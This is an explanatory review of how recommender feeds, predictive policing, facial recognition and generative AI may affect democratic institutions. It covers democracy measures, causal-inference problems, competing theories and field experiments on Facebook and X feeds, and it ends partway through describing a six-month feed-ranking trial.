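# Do recommender systems, police AI and generative models affect political institutions differently?

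## Four AI technologies and the institutions they may affect

"Artificial intelligence" covers many loosely related kinds of software, and researchers who study its effects on politics often mean different ones. Some study recommender systems, which select and order what each person sees on Facebook, X or TikTok. Others study predictive policing software, which forecasts where crime will occur or who will be involved in it, or facial recognition, which matches a face in an image or video to a stored identity. Since late 2022, much of the attention has gone to generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video.

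Companies run the feeds, police forces run the forecasts and most of the politically contested cameras, and almost anyone can run a chatbot. Some cross-country research nevertheless gives each country a single AI score, and finds that higher scores are associated with less democracy. A legislator could not tell from that finding whether to worry about feeds or cameras. More generally, if two of these technologies reach a country in the same years and its democracy then declines, it is hard to tell which one is responsible, if either.

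### How the technologies work

Most social media users have more posts waiting than they will ever scroll through, so the order affects which ones they see. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes the ranking in four steps. The software first gathers every post from the user's friends, followed pages and groups, except those flagged for breaking the rules. A lightweight model then cuts this pool to about 500. Larger models predict whether the user will, for example, scroll past each post, comment on it or follow its link. Finally, the system combines the predictions into one relevance score per post and sorts by it, adjusting the order so that several videos do not appear in a row. Meta says the system has over 100 prediction models and more than 2 billion users.

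A platform sets its priorities when it decides how to weight and combine the predictions. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that nearly every recommender system is built around engagement, such as likes, replies, shares and watch time. A platform may also care about revenue or civic health, but only engagement gives it feedback on every post it shows. In 2023 Twitter (now X) published part of its code, and *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing 2023) reports the weights from an accompanying file. A like counted as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered as 75.

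Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a hypothetical post A and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. With a weight of 0.5 for a like and 27 for a reply, those two actions give the post a score of 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 27, or about 0.08. Post B has only a 5% chance of a like but a 2% chance of a reply, so it scores about 0.57 and ranks far above A.

Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016. Before that, users saw, with few exceptions, only what the accounts they followed had posted or reshared, roughly what people call a chronological feed. Facebook and X both still offer a feed limited to followed accounts, though X opens on the ranked one. Outsiders now know less about X's ranking than they did in 2023. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), the code X released in January 2026 replaces hand-written ranking features with a model adapted from Grok-1, a language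 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The release appears to omit the model's weights. Gregor Wiedemann, in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, argues that any political slant is now in the trained model and can't be found by reading the code.

Predictive policing comes in two forms. The place-based form rests on environmental criminology, the study of how surroundings shape crime, which holds that offences cluster in "hot spots". According to speakers at a National Academies workshop in the United States, analysts combine historical crime data with features of an area to estimate where risk is highest, and patrols are sent there. The police in Indio, California, built such a model for burglary. The CNA's *The Use of Predictive Analytics in Policing* lists the model's inputs as socioeconomic data on each small census area, probation data, school absences and truancy arrests. Past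 truancy rates were strongly related to current burglary. Everyone living in an area the forecast marks is subject to it, though most have committed no offence.

Person-based predictive policing scores individuals. The National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) defines it as using data to predict who is more likely to be involved in crime, "either as a perpetrator of crime or a victim of crime". Slides in the National Academies collection describe Chicago's programme as largely a "de facto victim prediction system", with interventions that nobody properly defined or managed, although the press treated its list as a register of future criminals. The same slides suggest that person-based policing has probably been rare.

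The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* reports that the US National Institute of Justice funded seven agencies to develop predictive models in 2009 and backed projects in Chicago and Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2011. Predictive policing has continued after those early projects. Tim Cushing's *Predictive policing*, in Techdirt, relayed a finding by the news site 404 Media in September 2026 that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass leads to local police, who stop drivers they do not suspect of any specific crime.

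Facial recognition starts with a watch list, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. The software converts each photograph into a long string of numbers, and pictures of the same person produce similar strings. It does the same to the face of everyone who passes a camera, whether or not they know it, and measures how close the result is to each entry on the list. If the closest match passes a threshold, an officer gets an alert and decides whether to stop the person. The operator's choice of threshold affects both how many people are wrongly flagged and how many people on the list are missed. Suppose 10,000 people pass a camera, five of them are on the list, and the system wrongly flags one passer-by in a thousand. It will produce about ten false alerts and at most five correct ones.

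Police also run the software on stored footage, for example after a riot or a protest. Its accuracy improved sharply in the 2010s with deep neural networks, a type of machine learning, and police use spread afterwards. Its use is now routine enough to reach small forces. Hutchinson (2026), in *Fighting crime with code*, reported in November that police in Bedfordshire, an English county, were deploying facial recognition vans.

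A large language model (LLM), the kind of generative model behind ChatGPT, writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers train the model on a vast body of writing, adjusting it to predict the next token better. They then fine-tune it, often with human ratings of its answers, to make it helpful and less offensive.

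Fine-tuning has political side effects. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues note in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) that raters tend to reward answers that echo their own views, and that fine-tuned models have leaned libertarian and progressive on multiple-choice political tests, although they give much more balanced replies to ordinary questions. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and Summerfield and colleagues estimate that by 2024 it was producing more than 100 billion words a day. Campaigns, ministries and foreign propaganda offices can use a model, as can the company that trained it. The people affected include readers who have never used a chatbot and don't know that one wrote what they are reading.

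### How researchers score political institutions

Political institutions are the rules and bodies through which people win, use and check power, such as elections, courts, legislatures, a free press and the police. Some of their features are easy to record, such as whether a legislature has the legal right to investigate the president. Whether it seriously uses that right is a matter of judgement, so most modern democracy scores rely at least partly on experts.

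The largest such project is V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), based at the University of Gothenburg. It typically asks five experts to rate each feature of a country in each year. Experts differ in strictness and reliability, so V-Dem has some of them rate several countries, or rate invented cases that others also rate, and uses the overlaps to estimate these differences. A statistical model then weighs the ratings to produce a best estimate with a margin of error. V-Dem is confident of a real difference between two scores only when their margins do not overlap, so small institutional changes are hard to detect.

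From these ratings V-Dem builds indices. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, define the Electoral Democracy Index from five components, each between 0 and 1: elected officials (O), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A), suffrage (S), and freedom of expression with alternative sources of information (E). The formula is

Index = ½ × (O × C × A × S × E) + ½ × (O/8 + C/4 + A/4 + S/8 + E/4)

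The right-hand half is a weighted average, so strength in one component can make up for weakness in another. The left-hand half is a product, which a single weak component makes small even if the others are strong. An imaginary country with O and S at 1 and the other three components at 0.8 has an index of 0.68. If a clampdown on the press halves E to 0.4 and nothing else changes, the index falls to 0.50, roughly the level above which scholars tend to call a country an electoral democracy in a minimal sense. The weighted average alone would have fallen by only 0.10. Someone who sees only the two totals cannot tell that the press was the cause, so the components are often more informative than the index for working out which technology had which effect.

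The Center for Systemic Peace's *The Polity Project* is an older and narrower measure. It scores states from −10 (hereditary monarchy) to +10 (consolidated democracy) by subtracting an autocracy score from a democracy score. Countries at −6 or below count as autocracies, those at +6 or above as democracies, and those in between as "anocracies", or mixed regimes. Its six components cover how leaders come to office, what constrains them and how open political competition is. Press freedom is not a separate component, so a technology that harmed only journalism might barely change the score. The data end in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, so Polity can't be used to study the effects of LLMs.

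NELDA (National Elections across Democracy and Autocracy) records elections one by one. In *Which Elections Can Be Lost?*, Hyde and Marinov (2012) used three yes-or-no questions to identify elections that the government could lose: whether opposition was allowed, whether more than one party was legal, and whether voters had a choice of candidates. They ignored whether the government did lose, because choosing cases by their result biases any study of elections. Of nearly 2,400 first-round elections between 1945 and 2006, more than 500 failed the test. Two coders working on the same elections agreed at least 91% of the time on each question.

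The bar is deliberately low, so Iranian elections pass the opposition question even though the Guardian Council, a body of clerics and jurists, has approved only a small fraction of would-be candidates. Widespread fake videos or a frightened opposition would not change any of the three answers. To detect such effects, a researcher would need the NELDA items on media bias towards the incumbent, post-election protest and deadly violence, which the QoG Institute's *National Elections across Democracy and Autocracy* lists for elections up to 2020.

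### From exposure to institutions

A technology would affect a country's democracy score in three steps. The country's people or government become exposed to it, the exposure changes what people believe or do, and enough of these changes alter an institution. For example, a ranked feed might reward insults, politicians might start using them, and the legislature might become unable to pass budgets. Facial recognition could alter an institution without changing anyone's opinions, if people who fear identification stay away from protests and a government that faces no protests ignores the courts.

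Most studies observe only part of the path from a technology to an institution. An experiment on a feed can show that a few weeks of a different ranking changed users' attitudes, but it ends long before any effect on a parliament could appear. A cross-country comparison relates exposure to democracy scores without observing the steps between them. Making assumptions about the missing steps is risky. Jungherr (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, points out that most people follow the news loosely and rely on mental shortcuts and social ties when they make political choices, so a change in what they see need not change how they vote. Jungherr also separates effects on individuals, groups, elections and the rivalry between democracies and autocracies, and evidence at one of these levels does not carry over to another without an argument.

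These technologies have spread during a decline in democracy, which makes matters worse. *AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026) cites V-Dem figures showing that the level of democracy for the average person in 2024 was back to that of 1985, and that autocracies outnumbered democracies, 91 to 88, for the first time in twenty years. Since 2009, more people have lived in autocratizing countries than in democratizing ones. Ranked feeds, police forecasts and better face matching all came into wider use during those years. LLMs arrived well into the decline, so they could have added to it but cannot have started it.

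### Telling causes apart

Suppose that, over the six years in which the imaginary country's index fell from 0.68 to 0.50, most adults joined a platform with a ranked feed and the police installed facial recognition. Neither change necessarily caused the fall. A confounder, which is a third factor that affects both of the things being compared, could explain why they happened together. For example, children with bigger feet read better, but only because they tend to be older and have had more schooling, so age is the confounder. In the imaginary country, the confounder might be a new government that expanded the mobile network, bought cameras and put pressure on the press.

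Reverse causation is also possible, and it is an obvious worry with surveillance. A government that has already turned on its opponents has more reason to buy cameras, just as people with damp homes have more reason to buy dehumidifiers.

Randomised experiments deal with both problems. They assign a technology to people or places by chance, so that those that get it do not differ systematically from the rest in other ways. Platforms can randomise users' feeds and police forces can randomise patrol areas, but nobody can randomly assign facial recognition to countries.

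Experiments measure different things, from warmth towards a rival party to the number of burglaries, so researchers often express results in standard deviations (s.d.), a measure of how much values vary. Among adult men in many countries, the s.d. of height is about 7 centimetres, and a man one s.d. above average is taller than roughly 84% of the others. An effect of 0.1 s.d. on height would be 7 millimetres. Using the same unit lets researchers compare the sizes of effects, but a change of 0.1 s.d. in warmth towards a rival party may matter very differently to a democracy than the same change in burglaries.

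Where experiments are impossible, researchers often follow many countries over time and add fixed effects. Country fixed effects remove lasting differences between countries, and year fixed effects remove worldwide shocks. If several friends weigh themselves every month on their own scales, comparing each reading with that friend's average removes the error of a scale that always reads two kilos heavy. Subtracting the group's average for each month removes the weight everyone gains at Christmas. But if one friend took up running and changed jobs in the same month, neither step would separate the effects of the two changes. Fixed effects likewise cannot separate the effects of recommender feeds and police cameras in a country that acquired both together.

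An instrument is a source of variation that affects the outcome only through the cause being studied. It can sometimes reveal an effect that a simple comparison would misstate. For example, keen students attend more lectures and also get better marks, so comparing students by attendance overstates the benefit of lectures. But suppose roadworks on one bus route make the students who live along it miss four lectures each, and their marks drop by two points against similar students elsewhere. Each lecture then seems to be worth half a point, unless the roadworks also made those students sleep less. To separate the effects of two technologies, a study needs at least two instruments, and they must affect the two technologies in different proportions.

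## Theories of how each technology could change politics

Theorists disagree about whether to expect feeds, police forecasts, cameras and chatbots to affect politics differently. Some expect each technology to have its own effects, because each makes something different easier to do. Others think all of them are part of one process, in which companies and governments gain power by collecting data and predicting behaviour. Still others think the outcome depends mainly on what the people in government want. Several writers hold more than one of these views.

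### Each technology makes something different cheap

A recommender system makes it easy to reach strangers, so someone with 200 followers can reach a million people if a post draws enough replies. Predictive policing reduces the work of deciding where to send officers. Facial recognition makes it easier to identify a person in a crowd, which otherwise takes an officer who knows the person or hours of comparing photographs. A generative model makes writing easy, so the thousandth version of a letter takes almost no effort.

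Recommender systems and facial recognition matter to different people. Politicians and journalists compete for attention, so recommender systems should alter how parties and newspapers behave by changing how people win it. Facial recognition can identify strangers in a crowd, which is much more useful to a government that fears protests than to a newspaper. If this is right, the two technologies will affect different institutions, and a law that limits one will not reduce harm from the other.

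The technologies may even have opposite effects. Plurality's *A Widening Gulf* distinguishes "anti-social" threats to democracy, which weaken the ties between citizens, from "centralizing" ones, which let small groups watch everyone else and set the rules they live by. It puts foundation models, the large models behind chatbots, in the centralizing group. Someone who worries mainly about floods of fake news would probably put them in the anti-social group, so people can agree that the effects are distinct and still disagree about what they are.

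Jungherr expects any advantage a campaign gains from AI to be short-lived, because rivals can buy the same tools and learn from its successes. Protesters can't catch up with a police camera network in this way.

### One process behind all of them

*Democratization in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024), the introduction to a journal's special issue, extends the social theorist Shoshana Zuboff's idea of "surveillance capitalism" to governments. In its summary of her theory, companies treat human experience as a free raw material, turn it into data about behaviour, and use the data to predict and steer what people do next. The introduction argues that the main novelty of AI is "automated hyper-personalization", in which software makes decisions or recommendations about each person from data about that person or their group. Feeds use past clicks, and predictive policing uses past behaviour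 and home neighbourhood.

The economist Daron Acemoglu also sees a common direction. In *Harms of AI* (2021), he argues that companies and governments are developing AI in ways that strengthen them against workers and citizens, and that more competition between companies may not be enough to stop this. *Power and Progress*, his book with Simon Johnson, describes a single "antidemocratic trajectory" that authoritarian governments and technology companies are imposing on everyone else (extract on the Porchlight Books website).

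Neither Acemoglu nor Zuboff thinks the technology makes this inevitable. In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (2019), Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism "an economic creation" that democracies can restrain or even outlaw. *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?* (2022) describes it as what happened when American democracy "stood down". Taken literally, that means the political failure came before the data collection. A study that found more data collection in weaker democracies would therefore fit Zuboff's account without showing that the collection had weakened democracy.

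*Digital Dystopia*, by the economist Jean Tirole, develops the idea as a mathematical model. It starts from the fact that people want others to think them trustworthy. A government can publish a score, perhaps just a blacklist, that reflects how people treat one another. If the government also lowers people's scores for political dissent, an honest critic gets the same score as a cheat, and employers and customers cannot tell them apart.

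Suppose an honest decorator needs strangers to let her into their homes. A good score is worth 10 to her, and speaking out about politics is worth 6. If the score covers only honesty, she can speak out and keep her good score. If it also covers politics, she would lose her good score by speaking out, so she keeps quiet. In a village where her customers already know she is honest, a good score might be worth only 2, and she would speak out even if the score covered politics. Tirole accordingly finds that such scores control people best where ties are weak, as between strangers in a large city.

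Blacklists that mix cheats with dissidents also work less well when many people dissent. Suppose a town has ten cheats, all on the blacklist. If the list also includes five honest dissidents, two in three of the people on it are cheats, and being listed seriously damages a person's reputation. If it includes 40 honest dissidents, only one in five is a cheat, and anyone listed can plausibly claim it was for their politics. A government can add pressure by lowering the ratings of people who associate with dissidents, and Tirole notes that facial recognition has made it much cheaper to map who associates with whom.

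The same model applies to platforms. Politicians take the place of citizens because they need voters' good opinion, and what the platform chooses to reveal about them takes the place of the score. A platform could show more damaging stories about a politician who wanted stricter antitrust policy, and politicians who understood this might stop calling for tougher enforcement.

Tirole calls the paper an exercise in "(social) science fiction" and does not claim that such schemes are already widespread. In the model, a state includes politics in the score only if it is sufficiently autocratic.

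The idea of a shared process fits some of the technologies better than others. Place-based predictive policing forecasts crime on streets without profiling individuals, and a generative model can write a leaflet without data about its reader. Data also gives less political power than it might seem to. Jungherr points out that people vote rarely, that modellers mostly cannot see how they voted, and that people with little interest in politics are especially hard to predict. The holders of the data also differ. The special issue's introduction describes Western technology companies as holding political power without democratic legitimacy, and Chinese ones as surrogates of the Communist Party. Strengthening whoever holds the data could therefore weaken the government in one country and entrench the government in another.

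### What the government wants

Beraja and Yuchtman (2025) argue in *Generalized Disruption* that the effect of "smart city" systems on people's welfare depends fundamentally on the aims of those who control the state. These systems, which dozens of countries have bought, combine surveillance cameras with software that directs police, traffic and health services. A government can use the same cameras to clear a road for an ambulance or to find the organisers of a march. Beraja and Yuchtman also cite evidence that weak democracies and autocracies import the technology in years of unrest, so unrest may cause both the surveillance and the institutional decline.

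The Digitalist Papers' *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2026) applies similar reasoning to everyone in politics. It argues that AI helps good and bad actors pursue the goals they already had. A foreign intelligence service that lacked fluent speakers can now write propaganda in its target's language, and a challenger without money can produce advertisements.

If aims decided everything, the harmful features of these systems should cluster in autocracies. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, expected to find large differences of this kind when they compared six systems:

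- licence-plate cameras in the United States
- facial recognition vans in Britain
- a welfare-fraud detector in Amsterdam
- an Israeli military targeting system used in Gaza
- a police data platform in Xinjiang, in western China
- a facial recognition payment system on the Moscow metro

There is no clean division between police surveillance in Xinjiang and in the United States and Britain. The Xinjiang platform and the American camera systems both merge data from many sources. American police must record a reason for each search of the camera data, but the reasons are often too vague to audit. British police have wide discretion over how they use facial recognition vans.

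This is some evidence against the idea that only the regime matters. But the study examined features that enable abuse and left those that restrain it for later work, so it cannot show that democracies are no better than autocracies at restraining these systems. Officials formally dismantled only one of the six systems, Amsterdam's, after audits for bias.

Lower costs can also make it difficult to explain political change by a government's aims alone. The economist Lionel Page (2026), in *AI and democracy: friend or foe?*, gives the example of East Germany's secret police, the Stasi. Towards the end it had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for 16 million people, or one for every 60 inhabitants. Page argues that an AI agent could follow each citizen's messages at a fraction of that cost. A government that had always wanted to watch everyone could then do so.

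### Where each effect should appear first

Jungherr looks for effects at four levels, which helps turn these theories into predictions. The individual level concerns self-rule, which depends partly on the information people get, and the group level concerns equality. Crime records over-represent groups that have long been marginalised, so forecasts trained on these records can direct police back to the same people. In American states that take the vote from people with felony convictions, this could eventually change who is allowed to vote.

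At the level of institutions, Jungherr looks at elections, which settle conflicts peacefully only while each side believes it could win. AI probably cannot predict voters well enough to remove the uncertainty about who will win, but if people believe it can, losers have a pretext for rejecting the result. The last level is the rivalry between political systems. Autocracies learn little about their own officials and citizens because they silence the press, and mass data collection might give them some of the missing information.

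Summerfield and colleagues instead divide the effects of generative AI into epistemic, material and foundational ones. Epistemic effects change citizens' ability to make informed choices. Material effects change the machinery of democracy. For example, American activists have used a tool called EagleAI to challenge voters' registrations, and they could file more challenges just before a deadline than officials can check. Foundational effects change democratic principles such as accountability. An airline has already tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot's bad advice by calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, and a ministry might do the same. Epistemic and material effects could appear within one election campaign, while foundational effects are slower and more diffuse.

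If each technology has its own effect, these mechanisms suggest where to look for it. The timings are rough and based on how often each institution acts. Police send out patrols every day, while voters choose a legislature every few years.

| Technology | What should change first | Where | Harmful direction | Favourable direction | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender system | The press and competition between parties, then the legislature | Democracies, where politicians need attention to win | Harsher conflict and fewer compromises | People see more opposing views; new movements find an audience | One or two election cycles |
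| Predictive policing | Police stops, then court cases | Democracies whose courts hear complaints | Police stop some groups more often, without better reason | Less crime with the same number of officers | Months for patrols; a decade or more for the electorate |
| Facial recognition | Protest, and with it freedom of association | Autocracies and weak democracies | Fewer people protest, and governments ignore critics | Better public services from smart-city systems; faster arrests of wanted suspects | Months after cameras cover a city |
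| Generative model | Procedures open to anyone's text, such as public consultations and voter-roll challenges | Democracies, where officials must respond | Officials cannot keep up, and genuine submissions go unread | Cheaper campaigning and participation; better answers about public services | One campaign or consultation |

Some evidence already supports the favourable predictions about generative models. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025) reports that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab is deploying AI moderators for public discussions in more than 40 countries. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which an LLM suggested politer wording to Americans arguing about gun control. Participants accepted about two thirds of the suggestions, and those who accepted them had better conversations and showed more respect for their opponents' right to disagree.

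Jungherr warns that minority views may vanish when software summarises a debate, because software that learns typical patterns favours common opinions. Jungherr also predicts that if generated falsehoods become common enough, people who care about accuracy may value trusted news organisations more. But AI answers in search engines may reduce the traffic that small outlets depend on. The press could therefore end up more trusted and less diverse, which a single score for media freedom would not show.

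If all four technologies depend on the same data-gathering process, listing them in separate rows of the table is a mistake. All four should change institutions in the same direction, and the bodies that supervise the data holders, such as courts and regulators, should weaken first. The amount of data a company or ministry holds should matter more than the technology it uses. A country whose platforms track users closely but show them chronological feeds should fare about as badly as one with ranked feeds.

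If a technology's political effects depend mainly on governments' aims, the country where it is used matters most. Facial recognition would then reduce protest in autocracies but not in mature democracies, and autocratic governments would start acting against their opponents before buying the cameras. Evidence that protest fell about as much in mature democracies as in autocracies would count heavily against this view.

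### When the technologies work together

The predictions in the table assume that each technology acts alone, but often it does not. Suppose a campaign writes 10 posts by hand, and 200 followers see each one in a chronological feed, for a total of 2,000 views. With an LLM, it could write 1,000 posts and get 200,000 views. If the feed is instead ranked and shows one post in every hundred to an extra 50,000 people, the 10 handwritten posts would get 7,000 views in total, on average, and the LLM's 1,000 posts would get 700,000.

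On its own, the LLM adds 198,000 views and the ranking adds 5,000. Together they add 698,000. The remaining 495,000 belong to neither, because they exist only when both technologies are present. In general terms, if *F* is a country's exposure to ranked feeds and *G* its exposure to generated content, the combined effect is

Effect = *a* × *F* + *b* × *G* + *c* × *F* × *G*

If *c* is zero, each technology has a separate effect, but if *c* is large, the effect of generated content depends on the kind of feed that carries it. The dispute over Romania's 2024 presidential election, for example, concerned both coordinated accounts and the ranking that spread their posts.

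Surveillance systems also combine technologies. In Xinjiang, according to Sania and colleagues, the police platform takes in camera footage along with medical, utility, location and phone data, and fairly simple rules then pick out people to detain. The rules depend heavily on that data, and they save officers from having to search it themselves. An LLM that reads citizens' messages, as Page imagines, would add another source. The first political effect of LLMs might then be that people in an autocracy say less, whereas the table places it in the consultations and campaigns of democracies. The boundaries between the technologies are also becoming less clear, since X now ranks posts with a model adapted from a language model.

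All this weakens the case for treating the effects as distinct, but it does not show that a single data-gathering process produces them. A ranked feed can spread machine-written posts without the campaign knowing anything about the people who read them. Technologies that act together can also have separate remedies. In the example above, returning to a chronological feed would cut the LLM campaign's views from 700,000 to 200,000 without restricting the LLM.

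## Field experiments on social media feeds

The best-known experiment that gave real users a chronological feed did not measurably change their politics. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran it with Meta during the 2020 US election and reported it in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They moved a random subset of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

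Their opinions hardly differed from those of people who kept the ranked feed. The researchers found no significant change in political knowledge, in how far apart people stood on issues, or in affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. The same collaboration cut reshared posts for some users and posts from like-minded sources for others. Neither change shifted attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

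### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking in that period to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes altered the ranked feed, which was the comparison group, partway through the experiment.

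Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower on the ranked feed than on the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after the election. If Meta's changes caused that whole fall and applied throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranked feed would have carried about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. This figure is rough because the two teams define "untrustworthy" differently and a surge in false election claims may have masked part of the fall. Even so, the objection reduces the reported difference without reversing it.

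The consequences for attitudes are harder to work out. The critique *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* says that Meta used the emergency measures to reduce polarization, and that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned them. If the measures worked, the comparison group had a calmer feed than usual, which could have hidden a harmful effect of the usual ranking. Guess and colleagues had cautioned in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results, but readers could not have learned from this that the ranking changed during the study. The public still does not know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what they did.

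### Switching X's ranking on and off

X offers both a ranked feed and a chronological one, so researchers can study its ranking without the company's help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues did this in the summer of 2023 and reported the results in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). The polling firm YouGov recruited active X users in the United States, of whom 76% were using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people finished.

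The researchers could therefore measure two effects. Among people who began on the chronological feed, comparing those assigned to stay with those assigned to move gives the effect of turning the ranking on. Among people who began on the ranked feed, the same comparison gives the effect of turning it off. About 85% said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers grouped people by assigned feed, whether or not they used it, so the results slightly understate the effect of using it.

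| Outcome after seven weeks | Began chronological, stayed | Began chronological, switched to ranked | Began ranked, stayed | Began ranked, switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's policy priorities that were Republican issues | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Held negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
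| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning on the ranking raised the emphasis on Republican priorities, such as immigration, inflation and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. The shift came from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

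Switching the ranking off did not significantly change any of these attitudes. That part of the study had about 3,800 participants, against 1,200 in the other, so a small sample cannot explain the lack of a significant effect. The 0.12 s.d. effect in the smaller part calls for more caution, because its plausible range runs from 0.04 to 0.21 and surprisingly large effects in modest samples often shrink in replications.

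Neither switch changed people's party identification or affective polarization. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions on current issues can shift in weeks, while deeper political identities may take much longer.

### Why switching off did not undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both their ranked and chronological feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Posts from political activists made up 27.3% and 21.5% respectively, and posts from news organisations 11.3% and 26.7%. People who were new to the ranked feed started following additional conservative activists but not additional liberal ones.

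Suppose a woman on the chronological feed follows 50 accounts that all post equally often. She switches to the ranked feed, sees posts from conservative activists and follows five of them. If she later switches back, those five will still write one in eleven of the posts she sees. A man who has used the ranked feed for years already follows activists he found through it, so he too will keep seeing their posts after he switches to the chronological feed.

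The researchers tested this by looking at what people would see on the chronological feed at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed than for those who had never left the chronological one. The chronological feed put the newest posts first for both groups, so the difference must come from whom they followed.

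The table is also consistent with this account. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed gave much the same answers about policy, Trump and Zelensky as people who had used it all along. But nobody in the study switched to the ranked feed and then back, so the persistence of its effects is inferred from two different groups. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also older, better educated and more interested in hard news. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for such differences, but an unmeasured trait, such as a wish for control, could still explain it.

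An experiment from the 2024 US election supports the idea that following accounts can change opinions. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), researchers used quiz incentives to get young adults to follow progressive-minded video creators, and the participants' policy attitudes moved to the left. The researchers encouraged another group to follow non-political creators, to check that the effect did not come simply from using social media more.

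Participants in the 2020 Facebook experiment already used a ranked feed, so the experiment could only measure the effect of switching it off. Finding no effect would be expected if the ranking had already shaped whom they followed, but also if it had never mattered, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching users between a platform's own feeds changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only how much hostile political content participants saw on X. Their browser extension sent each participant's feed to a server, where a large language model scored every political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between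 the parties. The software classified a post as hostile if it had at least four of the eight.

The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X in a web browser in July and August 2024. Their feeds stayed unchanged for three days. For the next seven, the browser extension moved hostile posts down for some people and up for others, and each group had a comparison group whose feed did not change. Participants then rated the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts rated it 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The effect was similar in both parties. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, stresses in Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power* that they only reordered posts and did not remove any.

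The researchers estimate that the experiment's effects, about two degrees, are similar in size to the change in Americans' feelings towards the other party over three years. That does not mean that feeds caused the long-run change. The ranges for both estimates also come close to including zero, at 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the warming and 0.2 to 4.8 for the cooling. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so it is not known how long the effects lasted.

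Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarization, so the two studies of X seem to disagree. Sample size probably doesn't explain the difference. Switching the ranking on had an estimated effect of −0.004 s.d., with a margin of error of about 0.035 either way, judging by its p-value. If people's thermometer ratings have an s.d. of 20 degrees, a two-degree shift is 0.1 s.d., well outside that margin. But Gauthier and colleagues' index combines affective polarization with party identification, which rarely changes, so it would dilute an effect on warmth alone.

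More probably, the two teams changed different things. Hostile posts made up about 11% of what Piccardi's participants saw, and moving them down cut that to about 1%. Gauthier and colleagues did not measure hostility, and the ranked feed they studied had more activists but also much more entertainment. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts did not attract more engagement than other political posts. If that holds generally, a ranking built on engagement would promote political posts without especially favouring hostile ones, and the two feeds could contain similar amounts of hostility.

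Timing may also matter. Piccardi's participants answered within a day, in a summer when Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race and a gunman tried to kill Trump. The X users in the other study answered after seven weeks, in 2023, when there was no presidential election.

### Longer trials and other platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six months of altered feeds would have a much larger effect than the two-degree rise in warmth reported after a week of calmer posts. The study ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 Americans. A browser extension applied one of five rankings to participants' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds at the same time. The first moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and the second also moved insults and outrage down. The third added posts that defied stereotypes of Democrats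 and Republicans, the fourth added posts likely to interest both sides, and the fifth added news from 95 credible outlets.

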